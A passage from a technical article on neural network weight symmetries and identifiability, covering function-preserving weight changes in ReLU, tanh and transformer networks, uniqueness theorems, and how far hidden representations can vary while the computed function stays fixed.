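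Mish only narrowly belongs in the last row. The slope of its odd part is 0.6 near zero and approaches 0.5 far from it, so a unit and its flipped copy differ by nearly a straight line. ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6, belongs there more clearly because its odd part stops rising once it reaches 3.

### Testing whether two networks are related

Theiss and colleagues calculate whether a chain of changes connects two networks. Searching for a chain by trial would be slow, and failing to find one would prove nothing. For ReLU, each neuron contributes $\tfrac12\mathbf{a}|z|+\tfrac12\mathbf{a}z$, where $z=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$. The first term has a crease where $z=0$. We call this set of inputs the neuron's hyperplane. It is a point for one input, a line for two, a plane for three, and so on. The first terms of neurons with the same hyperplane differ only in their coefficients, so we can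 add them up.

For each hyperplane $q$, the test computes a summed readout, with each neuron weighted by the length of its vector of incoming weights and bias:

$$\boldsymbol{\beta}_q=\sum_{j\text{ on }q}\|(\mathbf{w}_j,b_j)\|\,\mathbf{a}_j.$$

Everything else goes into a linear remainder:

$$\mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x})=\tfrac12\sum_{\mathbf{w}_j\neq 0}\mathbf{a}_jz_j+\sum_{\mathbf{w}_j=0}\mathbf{a}_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_j).$$

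Some combination of the changes in the catalogue turns one network into another if and only if the two networks have the same summed readout on every hyperplane and the same remainder. If one network lacks a hyperplane that the other has, its summed readout there counts as 0. The networks can have different numbers of neurons.

Take the usual $|x|$ network and this version of it, which has three ordinary neurons and a constant one:

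$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-3)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1).$$

At $x=-2$ it gives 0 − 1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and at $x=2$ it gives 4 − 5 + 0 + 3 = 2. The test below compares the two networks and also includes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a network that should fail.

| Network | Summed readout at x = 0 | Summed readout at x = −3 | Linear remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two neurons | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | ½(x − x) = 0 |
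| New version | 2 | −√10 + √10 = 0 | ½(2x − (x + 3) − (x + 3)) + 3 = 0 |
| 2 ReLU(x) | 2 | 0 | x |

The first two rows agree, so the networks are related. The third has the correct corner in the correct place but differs by a straight line. The network $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals $|x|$ for all $x \ge 1$ but not everywhere. It is ruled out because it has no neuron with a corner at 0.

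The proof of the "if" part shows how to turn the usual network into the new version. We first combine the new version's neurons with copies of the usual network's neurons whose readouts are negated. In this combined set, the neurons with a corner at 0 add up to $x$, those with a corner at −3 add up to $-(x+3)$, and the constant neuron adds 3, so the total is zero. Because the set consists of two linear groups and a constant that sum to zero, we can add it to the usual network without changing the function. Each original neuron then cancels with its negated copy, leaving the new version, which no longer has a neuron that responds to −1 and −2 but not to 1 and 2.

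The test needs only small adjustments for other activations. With GELU, two neurons share a class if their incoming weights and biases are equal or are negatives of each other, and the test adds their readouts as they are. With sigmoid and tanh, the test subtracts the readouts of sign-flipped copies. With an activation like ELU, neurons share a class only if their incoming weights and biases are identical.

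The calculation takes little compute, but it requires exact matches. Corners at 0 and at 0.0001 belong to different classes, so two separately trained networks will almost always fail the test, even if they behave nearly alike. The test suits networks that someone has deliberately edited or derived from each other. Two networks that pass must compute the same function, but Theiss and colleagues do not claim that the catalogue accounts for every pair of equal functions.

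### What carries over to transformers

As Zhao and colleagues point out, a change of weights that leaves the function of one part of a deeper network unchanged also leaves the whole network's function unchanged. For example, we can reorder the neurons in any hidden layer of a deep ReLU network by moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. Deep ReLU networks also have hidden symmetries that arise only from composing layers. Some components allow further changes. Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's average over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation, so we can scale the weights just before it by a positive number without affecting the function or changing any other weight.

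Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow a much larger set of weight changes that leave the function unchanged. They represent text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector for each. A part of the network called an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first.

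Only these inner products affect the rest of the network. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), so that their inner product is 5. If we add each query's second number to its first, and subtract each key's first number from its second, we get (3, 2) and (3, −2), whose inner product is again 5. In general, if $G$ is any invertible matrix, the head works as before after the replacement

$$W_Q\to W_QG^{-1},\qquad W_K\to W_KG^{\top},$$

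because the two matrices enter only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. There is no activation function between them. This is the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe in two-layer linear networks, where multiplying the first weight matrix by $\mathbf{Q}$ and the second by $\mathbf{Q}^{-1}$ leaves their product unchanged.

Values can be transformed in the same way. A head multiplies them by an output matrix $W_O$ with nothing nonlinear in between, so we can replace $W_V$ by $W_VG$ and $W_O$ by $G^{-1}W_O$, where $G$ is an invertible matrix chosen separately from the one for queries and keys. If queries and values each have 64 numbers, one head has 4,096 adjustable numbers in the matrix for queries and keys and another 4,096 in $G$. A description of a single number in a query, such as the seventeenth, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

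Many recent language models encode word order in a way that reduces this freedom. With rotary position embeddings, the network rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The matrix $G$ must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after these rotations. If all the pairs rotate at different speeds, $G$ can only rotate each pair and scale both its numbers by the same factor. This leaves 64 adjustable numbers out of 4,096. The freedom between values and outputs is unchanged.

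A transformer layer adds up the outputs of several attention heads, so their order doesn't matter. More changes are possible in special cases, as with duplicate neurons and neurons whose readout weights are zero. If a head's product $W_VW_O$ is zero, its queries and keys can be anything. If two heads always attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, only the sum of their products $W_VW_O$ affects the output.

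*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two sets of weights in a multi-head attention module to define the same function. Its practical aim is to build a network that takes another network's weights as input and treats equivalent weights as the same. It also provides more than 125,000 small transformer checkpoints, trained to recognise handwritten digits or to sort news texts by topic. The conditions cover the attention module, so they don't by themselves give a complete list of equivalent weights for a whole transformer.

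One change does involve the whole network. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. If we rotate everything that the layers write to the residual stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it, nothing else should change. Whether this works depends on the normalisation before each reading. Root-mean-square normalisation divides a vector by the root of the average of its squared entries, which a rotation preserves. For example, this root is about 3.54 for both (3, 4) and its rotated version (5, 0). Layer normalisation first subtracts the average entry, which turns the two vectors into (−0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −2.5). These differ in length, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result.

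Both kinds of normalisation usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned number. One has to move this multiplication into the next weight matrix before rotating. With layer normalisation, one can similarly build the subtraction of the average into the matrices that write to the stream, and then rotate freely. Engineers use such rotations before rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, which is relevant to robustness.

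The neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers can be transformed in fewer ways without changing the function than the coordinates of its queries or residual stream, because the neurons have an activation function. GELU rules out rotations and even rescaling. Many newer models, however, use gated layers, in which a neuron's activity is the product of a SiLU and a plain weighted sum. Multiplying the weights of the plain sum by any nonzero factor and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. The function therefore does not determine the size or sign of a neuron's activity in such a model.

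### Learning new symmetries automatically

People found all the changes described so far by noticing algebraic identities. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to find such changes. It takes another network's parameters and an instruction for how far to move them, and returns new parameters. Training penalises any change in that other network's output, and any difference between the result of two moves in a row and the result of the combined move. Leaving the parameters where they are would avoid both penalties, so training also favours steps of a chosen size.

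On small networks where the correct answer is known, the method approximately recovers changes of basis in a linear network and positive rescalings in a ReLU network with four hidden neurons. A separate solver finds families of changes with up to eight dimensions in such networks without being given their number in advance.

The new results use the weaker standard of equal output on a fixed batch of inputs. They rely on compensation between neurons, which the $|x|$ network can illustrate with the single input 2. If we change the second neuron's incoming weight from −1 to 3, that neuron contributes 6. The first neuron has activity 2, so its readout must be −2 to keep the total at 2. The new network, $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$, matches $|x|$ for every positive input, including 2, but gives 0 instead of 2 at −2.

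As with a training set, $k$ neurons are usually enough to restore the outputs on $k$ inputs after any change to the other neurons, and Zhao and colleagues give the formula for those $k$ neurons' readouts. In a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and no biases, a batch of 20 inputs leaves 880 of the 1,100 weights free. They also prove that, for smooth activations, a broad class of changes that preserve the outputs on a batch of $k$ inputs can be split into steps that each involve at most $k+1$ neurons. It is therefore reasonable to search for such changes in small parts of a large network. In a ReLU network with 88 weights, searching the 10 weights around one neuron gave an output error 5.8 times smaller than searching all 88, for moves of similar size.

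Without being given the formula, the learning method found compensating weight changes in sigmoid networks. With one input, it moved the adjustable weights by a median of 12% while the output hardly changed. The same move changed the output much more on fresh inputs. In a tanh network with two hidden layers, the method learned to change the first and last weight matrices together while the middle one stayed fixed. On 24 fixed inputs, these moves changed the output much less than random moves of similar size.

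The largest test used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and one fixed text of 16 tokens. In one feedforward layer, the method changed a neuron's incoming weights and bias, along with the outgoing weights of the neurons that compensate for it. The model's outputs drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Leaving out the compensation increased the drift 49-fold, so the low drift depended on the learned adjustment. But the median change to the selected weights was only 0.069%, and the test covered only one short text. I take this as evidence that the search can run on a real language model, but not that it has found a large new freedom to change the model's weights. None of the newly learned changes preserves the function on every input, so they don't extend the list of changes that do.

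## When the function fixes the weights: one hidden layer and smooth activations

To prove that a list of function-preserving changes is complete, we need a theorem that starts from two networks with the same function and shows how their weights must be related. Such theorems exist for several kinds of network. They differ in their assumptions about the activation, in how many exceptional weights they exclude, and in whether they narrow the weights down to one set or only to a finite number of sets.

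### Why a minimal tanh network has essentially one set of weights

Sussmann proved the oldest of these theorems in 1992, for tanh networks with one hidden layer. As Vanelli and Hendrickx (2024) summarise it in *Local Identifiability of Fully-Connected Feed-Forward Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics*, two irreducible networks of this kind compute the same function if and only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. A network is irreducible if no neuron has a readout of 0, no neuron has incoming weights that are all 0 (such a neuron only adds a constant), and no two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal or are negatives of each other.

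The proof rests on linear independence. If neurons are distinct in the above sense, no weighted sum of their activities is constant unless all the weights in the sum are 0. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, show this by feeding the neurons complex numbers. For complex inputs, tanh has poles, points near which it grows without limit. With one input, the neuron $\tanh(wx+b)$ has its poles at

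$$x=\frac{-b+i\pi(k+\tfrac12)}{w},\qquad k=0,\pm1,\pm2,\dots$$

The poles closest to the real line are a distance $\pi/(2|w|)$ above and below it. This distance is 1.57 for $\tanh(x)$ and 0.52 for $\tanh(3x)$. The following argument is slightly simplified.

1. Suppose a weighted sum of distinct neurons is constant, with no weight equal to 0. Pick a neuron with the largest $|w|$. Neurons with a smaller $|w|$ have no poles as close to the real line as its closest ones.
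2. A neuron with an equally large $|w|$ has poles at the same height, but they are in the same place only if $-b/w$ is the same too. The two neurons would then be equal or opposite, which we have excluded.
3. So nothing cancels the pole, and the sum cannot be constant after all.
4. Now take two irreducible networks with the same function and subtract one from the other. Group the neurons that are equal or opposite. A group has at most one neuron from each network, and by linear independence its total weight must be 0. A neuron alone in its group would need readout 0, so every neuron has exactly one partner in the other network, with the same readout after any sign flip.

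With several inputs, the same reasoning works along a straight line through input space, if we choose the line so that distinct neurons stay distinct on it. The matching also shows that both networks have the same number of neurons, so an irreducible tanh network is minimal.

Each defect breaks step 4. If two neurons in the same network coincide, they fall in the same group, and the argument fixes only the sum of their readouts. A neuron with readout 0 drops out of the subtraction, so its incoming weights can be anything. A constant neuron merges with the output bias.

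A minimal tanh network with two hidden neurons thus has exactly eight versions, since the neurons can be in two orders and each order allows four sign patterns. A sign flip multiplies a whole feature by −1, which leaves the product of any two of its entries unchanged, so all eight versions have the same RSM. By contrast, the RSM entries of the $|x|$ network could take any positive value, even though its parameters were identifiable.

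Two tanh networks with one input that agree on any interval, however short, agree everywhere, because tanh is analytic (it equals a power series near every point). So knowing the function only for lengths of at least 1 would have been enough with tanh, although it wasn't with ReLU.

### Two extensions and what they leave out

Zhao and colleagues credit Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, with a uniqueness result for activations that satisfy $\sigma(0)=0$, $\sigma'(0)\neq0$ and $\sigma''(0)=0$. Tanh does. But for networks with one hidden layer these three conditions can't be the whole story. The activation $\sigma(z)=z+z^3$ satisfies them too, and

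$$5\sigma(x)-\sigma(2x)=3\sigma(2x)-\sigma(3x)=3x-3x^3.$$

No single neuron computes this function, since $a\,\sigma(wx)=awx+aw^3x^3$ never has coefficients of opposite sign, and a nonzero bias would add a term in $x^2$. Both networks are therefore minimal, and reordering neurons and flipping signs cannot turn one network into the other.

The same survey credits Kůrková and Kainen (1994) with a result for activations that level off to a constant on both sides. Again something must be missing from the summary. Take the clipped ReLU, $\rho(t)=\min(1,\max(0,t))$, which is flat below 0 and above 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that $\rho(t)=\tfrac12\rho(2t)+\tfrac12\rho(2t-1)$, and it follows that

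$$\rho(t)+\rho(2t)=3\rho(t)-\rho(2t-1).$$

At $t=0.75$, for instance, both sides give 1.75. The graph has three corners and a single neuron can produce only two, so these are again two minimal networks with the same function and different features. A correct theorem for either family of activations needs a further assumption that excludes such identities.

### Deep tanh networks

Fefferman (1994) proved the first uniqueness theorem for networks with several hidden layers. He too used the poles of tanh. In $\tanh(\tanh(x))$, for example, the inner tanh has a pole at $1.57i$. As $x$ approaches it, the inner value grows without limit and passes through one pole of the outer tanh after another. The poles of the whole function therefore cluster around $1.57i$, at distances such as 0.21, 0.13 and 0.09. One hidden layer produces isolated poles and a second makes poles cluster around those, so the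 function's poles determine the number of layers as well as the weights.

To keep the clusters apart, Fefferman imposed several conditions on the network. According to Vlačić and Bölcskei, he required that every neuron connect to every neuron of the next layer, that only the last layer feed the output, and that the biases within a layer be nonzero and all different. In addition, if two neurons in a layer of $D$ neurons receive input from the same earlier neuron, the ratio of their two weights must not equal any fraction with a denominator of at most $100D^2$. For ten neurons, this rules out every fraction with a denominator up to 10,000. Weights drawn at random meet this last condition, but the theorem never applies to a network whose weights are rounded to whole numbers from −127 to 127 times a common scale, because their ratios all have denominators of at most 127.

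Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these conditions by asking a more general question. They define an affine symmetry of an activation $\rho$ as an identity

$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\rho(\beta_s t+\gamma_s)=\zeta\quad\text{for all }t,$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant and no smaller selection of the terms adds up to a constant. The odd symmetry $\tanh(t)+\tanh(-t)=0$ is one, and the clipped ReLU identity is another. Each can serve as a template for editing a network: remove some neurons, add others, and adjust the outgoing weights of those that stay. In the clipped ReLU example, the edit removes $\rho(2t)$, adds $\rho(2t-1)$ and raises the readout of $\rho(t)$ from 1 to 3. In a deep network it can be applied to any neurons that receive their input from the same earlier ones.

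The theorem concerns networks in which every neuron leads to an output and no such edit can remove a neuron. Edits connect every pair of these networks with the same function if and only if the empty network is the only one that computes zero on every input. Similarly, the linear equation $Ax=b$ has at most one solution for every $b$ exactly when $Ax=0$ has only the solution 0.

ReLU falls under the exception. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is never negative, a second ReLU leaves it alone, and

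$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=0.$$

This two-layer network, whose output draws on both layers, outputs zero for every input, yet no one-layer identity simplifies it. Vlačić and Bölcskei also find zero networks of this kind for leaky ReLU, the absolute value and the clipped ReLU.

For tanh they prove that none exists. The function therefore determines a tanh network of any depth, including its wiring and any connections that skip layers, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. Every neuron must have a path to the output, no neuron can be constant, and no two neurons with the same inputs can have weights and biases that are all equal or all opposite. This result answers a question that Fefferman left open. It also covers sigmoid networks, because we can rewrite any sigmoid network as a tanh network using $s(z)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$.

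The method doesn't cover the smooth activations in current language models. It requires any sum of copies of the activation to be constant if the sum's poles all stay within a bounded region. SiLU doesn't meet this condition, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)-\mathrm{SiLU}(-x)=x$ has no poles and isn't constant. The exact form of GELU doesn't meet it either, since GELU itself has no poles and isn't constant.

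### Polynomial activations and "almost all" networks

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies activations of the form $z^r$, using algebra instead of complex analysis. For these activations, reordering hidden units and rescaling them by any nonzero factor always preserve the function. The paper calls a representation unique if these changes produce every other network of the same shape with the same function. It calls a representation finite-to-one if there are only finitely many such networks, up to these changes.

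Even a minimal network can have infinitely many. With squares, two inputs and one output, for any angle $\theta$

$$(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)^2+(y\cos\theta-x\sin\theta)^2=x^2+y^2.$$

Two neurons are necessary, and we can turn their incoming weights together through any angle. Cubes would prevent this, and so would a second output that weighs the two squares differently. For one hidden layer without biases, Usevich and colleagues give a sufficient condition. If $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs, with at least two inputs and two hidden neurons, almost all weights are unique when

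$$r\ge\frac{2d_1-\min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1)-1}.$$

In the example this gives $r\ge3$ for one output and $r\ge2$ for two. With 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output, it gives $r\ge5$. Wider layers need higher powers because the number of linearly independent powers of a given degree is limited. For example, the squares of weighted sums of 10 inputs span a space of 55 dimensions, so a 56th neuron is always redundant.

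For deep networks, they reduce the problem to pairs of successive layers. The whole network is finitely identifiable if each pair is finitely identifiable by itself, with its number of inputs taken as the narrowest width up to that point. Squaring as the activation is therefore enough whenever no layer is wider than the one before it and there are at least two outputs.

But a function with finitely many versions can still have more than one. For example, the function with outputs $(x^2+y^2)^2$ and $(x^2-y^2)^2$ has two versions that aren't related by reordering and rescaling neurons. The first hidden layer computes $x^2$ and $y^2$ in one version, and $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$ in the other. Someone inspecting the first version would report that each neuron in that layer responds to a single input, while someone inspecting the second would find no such neuron there. Usevich and colleagues conjecture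 that cases like this are rare.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, replace the single-power activation with a typical polynomial of high degree. They prove that if a deep network has no biases and at least two neurons in every layer before the output, almost every function it can compute comes from only finitely many parameter choices.

"Finitely many" refers to individual parameter settings, since a typical polynomial has no rescaling symmetry. Two hidden layers of ten neurons each can still be reordered in about 13 trillion ways, and the theorem gives no upper bound on the number of other equivalent settings. It does rule out a continuous path of equivalent networks.

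"Almost all" excludes a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random would fall in it with probability 0. The set includes every network with a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, because that neuron's incoming weights can then change without changing the function. Trained weights are not drawn at random, though. Shahverdi and colleagues also show that, for a non-negligible share of datasets, the gradient of the squared error vanishes at networks with such unused neurons. Gradient descent slows down near these points and may stop there, though some of them may be saddles rather than minima. I would therefore not dismiss the excluded networks.

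The theorem also can't be extended to other activations by approximating them. Polynomials can approximate ReLU as closely as we like on a bounded range. But with a typical polynomial activation, only finitely many weight settings give the same function for almost every network, while with ReLU there are always infinitely many, because the weights can be rescaled without changing the function.

Vanelli and Hendrickx prove a weaker result for a wider range of activations. They consider fully connected layered networks without biases and with analytic activations satisfying $\sigma(0)=0$. For almost all such activations and almost all weights, no other weights within some small distance give the same function. Their smallest example is $\sigma(w_2\,\sigma(w_1x))$. With $\sigma(z)=z^2$, the output is $w_2^2w_1^4x^4$, which fixes only one combination of the two weights, so nearby weights can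 give the same function. With $\sigma(z)=z+z^2$, the coefficient of $x^4$ divided by that of $x^3$ is $w_1/2$, which determines $w_1$ and then $w_2$. GELU and SiLU are analytic and satisfy $\sigma(0)=0$, but a result about almost all activations doesn't guarantee that it holds for either of them.

### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

ReLU has a corner instead of poles, and the corner helps identify the weights in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues report that *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020) proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons share a hyperplane. That summary is too broad, because the three neurons of the tent network have different hyperplanes, with corners at −1, 0 and 1, and can still flip together without changing the function.

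Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that the earlier catalogue is complete for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof subtracts one network from another with the same function and merges neurons that are positive multiples of each other. A neuron alone on its hyperplane would leave a crease that no other neuron could smooth out, so after rescaling, only pairs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_j)$ can remain. These are the catalogue's linear groups. Each pair equals $z_j$, and the $z_j$ and the remaining output bias sum to zero. Any two networks with the same function therefore pass the earlier test of summed readouts and linear remainder.

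An example with two inputs shows how harmless a network with a hidden symmetry can look:

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-y-1)-6\\=\;&\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y+2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y+1)-10.\end{aligned}$$

At the origin, both sides equal −6, but the hidden activity is (0, 0, 0) in the first version and (2, 1, 1) in the second. The flip works because the incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero.

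Ramakrishnan also gives three conditions that together exclude any hidden symmetry. No readout is 0, no two neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases, and no set of the vectors $a_j\mathbf{w}_j$ can be made to add up to zero by choosing a plus or minus sign for each. The tent network violates the third condition because its products are 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero. Almost all weights satisfy the conditions, so almost every ReLU network with one hidden layer is identifiable. The conditions are harder to check for a given network, because 20 neurons already allow about 1.7 billion signed sums. A network can also be identifiable without meeting the conditions. The $|x|$ network is an example, since its incoming weights 1 and −1 are proportional.

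### Which theorem applies

All of these results assume that we know the function exactly, and on more than a finite set of inputs.

| Network | What must hold | What the function then fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, one hidden layer (Sussmann) | No readout of 0, no constant neuron, no two neurons equal or opposite | All weights, up to order and signs |
| Tanh or sigmoid, any depth (Vlačić and Bölcskei) | The same among neurons with the same inputs, and every neuron leads to an output | Wiring and weights, up to order and sign flips |
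| Powers, one hidden layer (Usevich and colleagues) | A power high enough for the width; almost all weights | All weights, up to order and rescaling |
| Powers, deep (Usevich and colleagues) | The same for each pair of layers | Finitely many versions, up to order and rescaling |
| Typical polynomial of high degree, deep (Shahverdi and colleagues) | No biases; almost all weights | Finitely many versions |
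| Almost any analytic activation with σ(0) = 0, deep (Vanelli and Hendrickx) | No biases, full connections; almost all weights | No equivalent weights nearby |
| ReLU, one hidden layer (Ramakrishnan) | No readout of 0, no proportional neurons, no signed sum equal to 0 | All weights, up to order and positive rescaling |

A network that is wider than its function requires does not meet the conditions for uniqueness. Suppose a tanh network with 100 hidden neurons computes exactly what 10 neurons could. If it were irreducible, Sussmann's matching would require it to have only 10 neurons, so some of its neurons must be unused, constant or coinciding. One spare neuron is enough to lose uniqueness. Usevich and colleagues prove for power activations without biases that adding one neuron to any hidden layer creates infinitely many versions of the network. For tanh, Zhao and colleagues cite a proof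 by Şimşek and colleagues that one extra neuron per layer joins all the separate reorderings of a minimal network into one connected set. With one hidden layer, this works by giving the spare neuron the same incoming weights as another neuron, then gradually shifting that neuron's outgoing weights to the spare one. The other neuron then becomes the spare, and the process can be repeated.

Trained weights are unlikely to be exactly equal, so a wide trained network may well meet the theorem's definition of minimal. But very different weights can still give almost the same function. For example, the neurons $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(1.001x)$, with readouts 0.3 and 0.7, are distinct, and their function fixes both readouts. Yet changing the readouts to 5.3 and −4.3 changes the output by no more than about 0.002 on any input.

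## How far hidden features can move while the function stays fixed

A linear network can compute the same function with almost any hidden activity. Adding an activation function fixes some of the hidden features, but other features can still be much larger.

### An elephant in a linear network

In a two-layer linear network, the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ affect the output only through their product $W_2W_1$. We can therefore replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $Q$ without changing the output, as with the queries and keys of an attention head. This turns every hidden vector $\mathbf h$ into $Q\mathbf h$.

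Take a network whose only job is to copy two numbers. If both matrices leave their input alone, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden vectors at right angles. The following matrices do the same job:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden vectors are now (5, 2) and (2, 1), only about 5 degrees apart. Judging by an RSM, the network would seem to treat the two inputs as nearly the same, yet its outputs are still (1, 0) and (0, 1).

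Braun and colleagues took this much further with a task in which a network outputs the properties of 16 items in a hierarchy. For a pea, one of the items, the correct outputs include "alive", "plant" and "vegetable" but not "animal". Each item's input is a random vector of 16 numbers, and the network has 16 hidden neurons and 31 outputs, the number of nodes in a binary tree with 16 leaves. The hidden activity is a table of 16 neurons by 16 items, and shading each cell by its value turns the table into a small picture. They found weights that solve the task and make this picture look like an elephant.

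The weights only have to satisfy two linear equations. Let $X$ hold the inputs, $Y$ the correct outputs and $E$ the picture. The first layer must satisfy $W_1X=E$, which has a solution for any $E$ because 16 random vectors in 16 dimensions are linearly independent. The readout must satisfy $W_2E=Y$, which has a solution whenever $E$ is invertible. If two columns of the drawing are identical, for instance, $E$ is not invertible, but tiny changes to the shading make it invertible. In practice, Braun and colleagues started from weights that roughly produced the elephant and used gradient descent to remove the remaining error.

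The 16 inputs span the input space, so the correct outputs fix $W_2W_1$. The elephant network therefore gives the same output for every input as any other linear network that solves the task, including networks whose RSM follows the hierarchy. Its RSM has a lot of structure, but none of it comes from the relationships between the items.

A linear network can also carry information that its output ignores. Suppose the output should equal $x_1$ while a second input $x_2$ varies freely. With one hidden neuron, $x_2$ has to stay out. With two, the hidden activity can be

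$$h_1=x_1+100x_2,\qquad h_2=100x_2,$$

and the readout $h_1-h_2$ recovers $x_1$. Nearly everything in the RSM now comes from an input that has no effect on the output. The general solution by Braun and colleagues has a term for such contamination, a second term in the readout that cancels it, and a condition that the hidden layer has enough room for the cancellation. In a shorter version of the paper, Braun and colleagues describe the hidden representations that remain possible as "almost arbitrary". The main restriction is that the layer must not lose anything the output needs.

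### Three operations on features

An activation function between the two matrices removes this freedom to mix neurons. For example, no ReLU layer could produce the rotated features of the $|x|$ network. Fewer function-preserving changes are known in this case, and Theiss and colleagues prove that they all affect the hidden layer through three operations and their reversals: adding a new feature, duplicating a feature, and scaling a feature by a nonzero number.

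| Change of weights | Effect on the features |
|---|---|
| Reordering | None, apart from their order |
| Positive rescaling, sign flip | Scaling |
| Duplicates | Duplication |
| Cancelling group, constant neurons | Addition, then duplication if there are several copies |
| Linear group, constant group | Addition of a feature and its flipped counterpart, then duplication |
| Linear duplicates, constant duplicates | Addition of the flipped counterpart of an existing feature, then duplication |

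The reversals remove an added feature, merge copies, or scale a feature back. For instance, flipping the tent network adds three flipped features and removes the three original ones.

Unlike in linear networks, no operation bends a feature into a different shape, so some features must stay. For ReLU, Theiss and colleagues call a hyperplane essential if its summed readout, as defined earlier, isn't zero. Every version of the network that the catalogue can reach has at least one neuron, facing either way, with its crease on each essential hyperplane. The $|x|$ network has a summed readout of 2 at $x=0$, so every such version must have a neuron with its crease there. It doesn't have to include both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and an earlier example with extra neurons had no $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

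Tanh networks preserve more of their features, as do networks with activations such as ELU, which have no useful relation between $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$. In both cases, every feature of a minimal network also appears in every wider network that computes the same function, though its sign may change for tanh. If the smallest tanh network for a function has 10 neurons, an equivalent network with 100 neurons contains all 10 features. It may also contain up to 90 others, and activity alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

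Theiss and colleagues claim that the catalogue of function-preserving changes is complete only for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where Ramakrishnan's proof applies. In other networks, a change outside the catalogue could remove a feature that they count as essential. They mention that in deeper networks an intermediate layer's geometry can even collapse without affecting the function. Their conclusions about how far features can move are safer, because every change they describe does preserve the function, and a longer catalogue could only add to the freedom.

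### The essential and auxiliary parts of an RSM

The three operations lead directly to a formula for the RSM. If $\mathbf v_j$ is the feature of neuron $j$, written as a column, then

$$\mathrm{RSM}=\sum_j \mathbf v_j\mathbf v_j^{\top},$$

with one term per neuron. Suppose several neurons are scaled copies of one feature $\mathbf f$, with scales $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots$. Their terms are $\alpha_1^2\,\mathbf f\mathbf f^{\top}$, $\alpha_2^2\,\mathbf f\mathbf f^{\top}$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma\,\mathbf f\mathbf f^{\top}$ with $\gamma=\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2+\dots$. Collecting the features from essential hyperplanes first and all the others second gives

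$$\mathrm{RSM}=\underbrace{\sum_\ell\gamma_\ell\,\mathbf f_\ell\mathbf f_\ell^{\top}}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\gamma_k'\,\mathbf u_k\mathbf u_k^{\top}}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

For ReLU, rescaling can change the weights $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ to any positive numbers without changing the function. GELU and tanh don't allow positive rescaling, so each weight is the number of copies of a neuron and must be a whole number. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its contribution to the RSM 100 times as large, while a tanh network needs 100 copies of the neuron for the same effect.

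Now add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)$ with readout 0 to the usual $|x|$ network. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 its feature is (1, 2, 4, 5), and the RSM becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&2\\0&0&2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&2&4&5\\2&4&8&10\\4&8&16&20\\5&10&20&25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4&4&5\\4&5&8&10\\4&8&17&22\\5&10&22&29\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix is the essential part and the second is the auxiliary part. Scaling the extra neuron multiplies the second matrix by the square of the scale factor. The table below shows how this changes the RSM's correlation with two other RSMs, computed over the six entries above the diagonal. One is from the original $|x|$ network, and the other is from a one-neuron network that computes a quite different function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)$.

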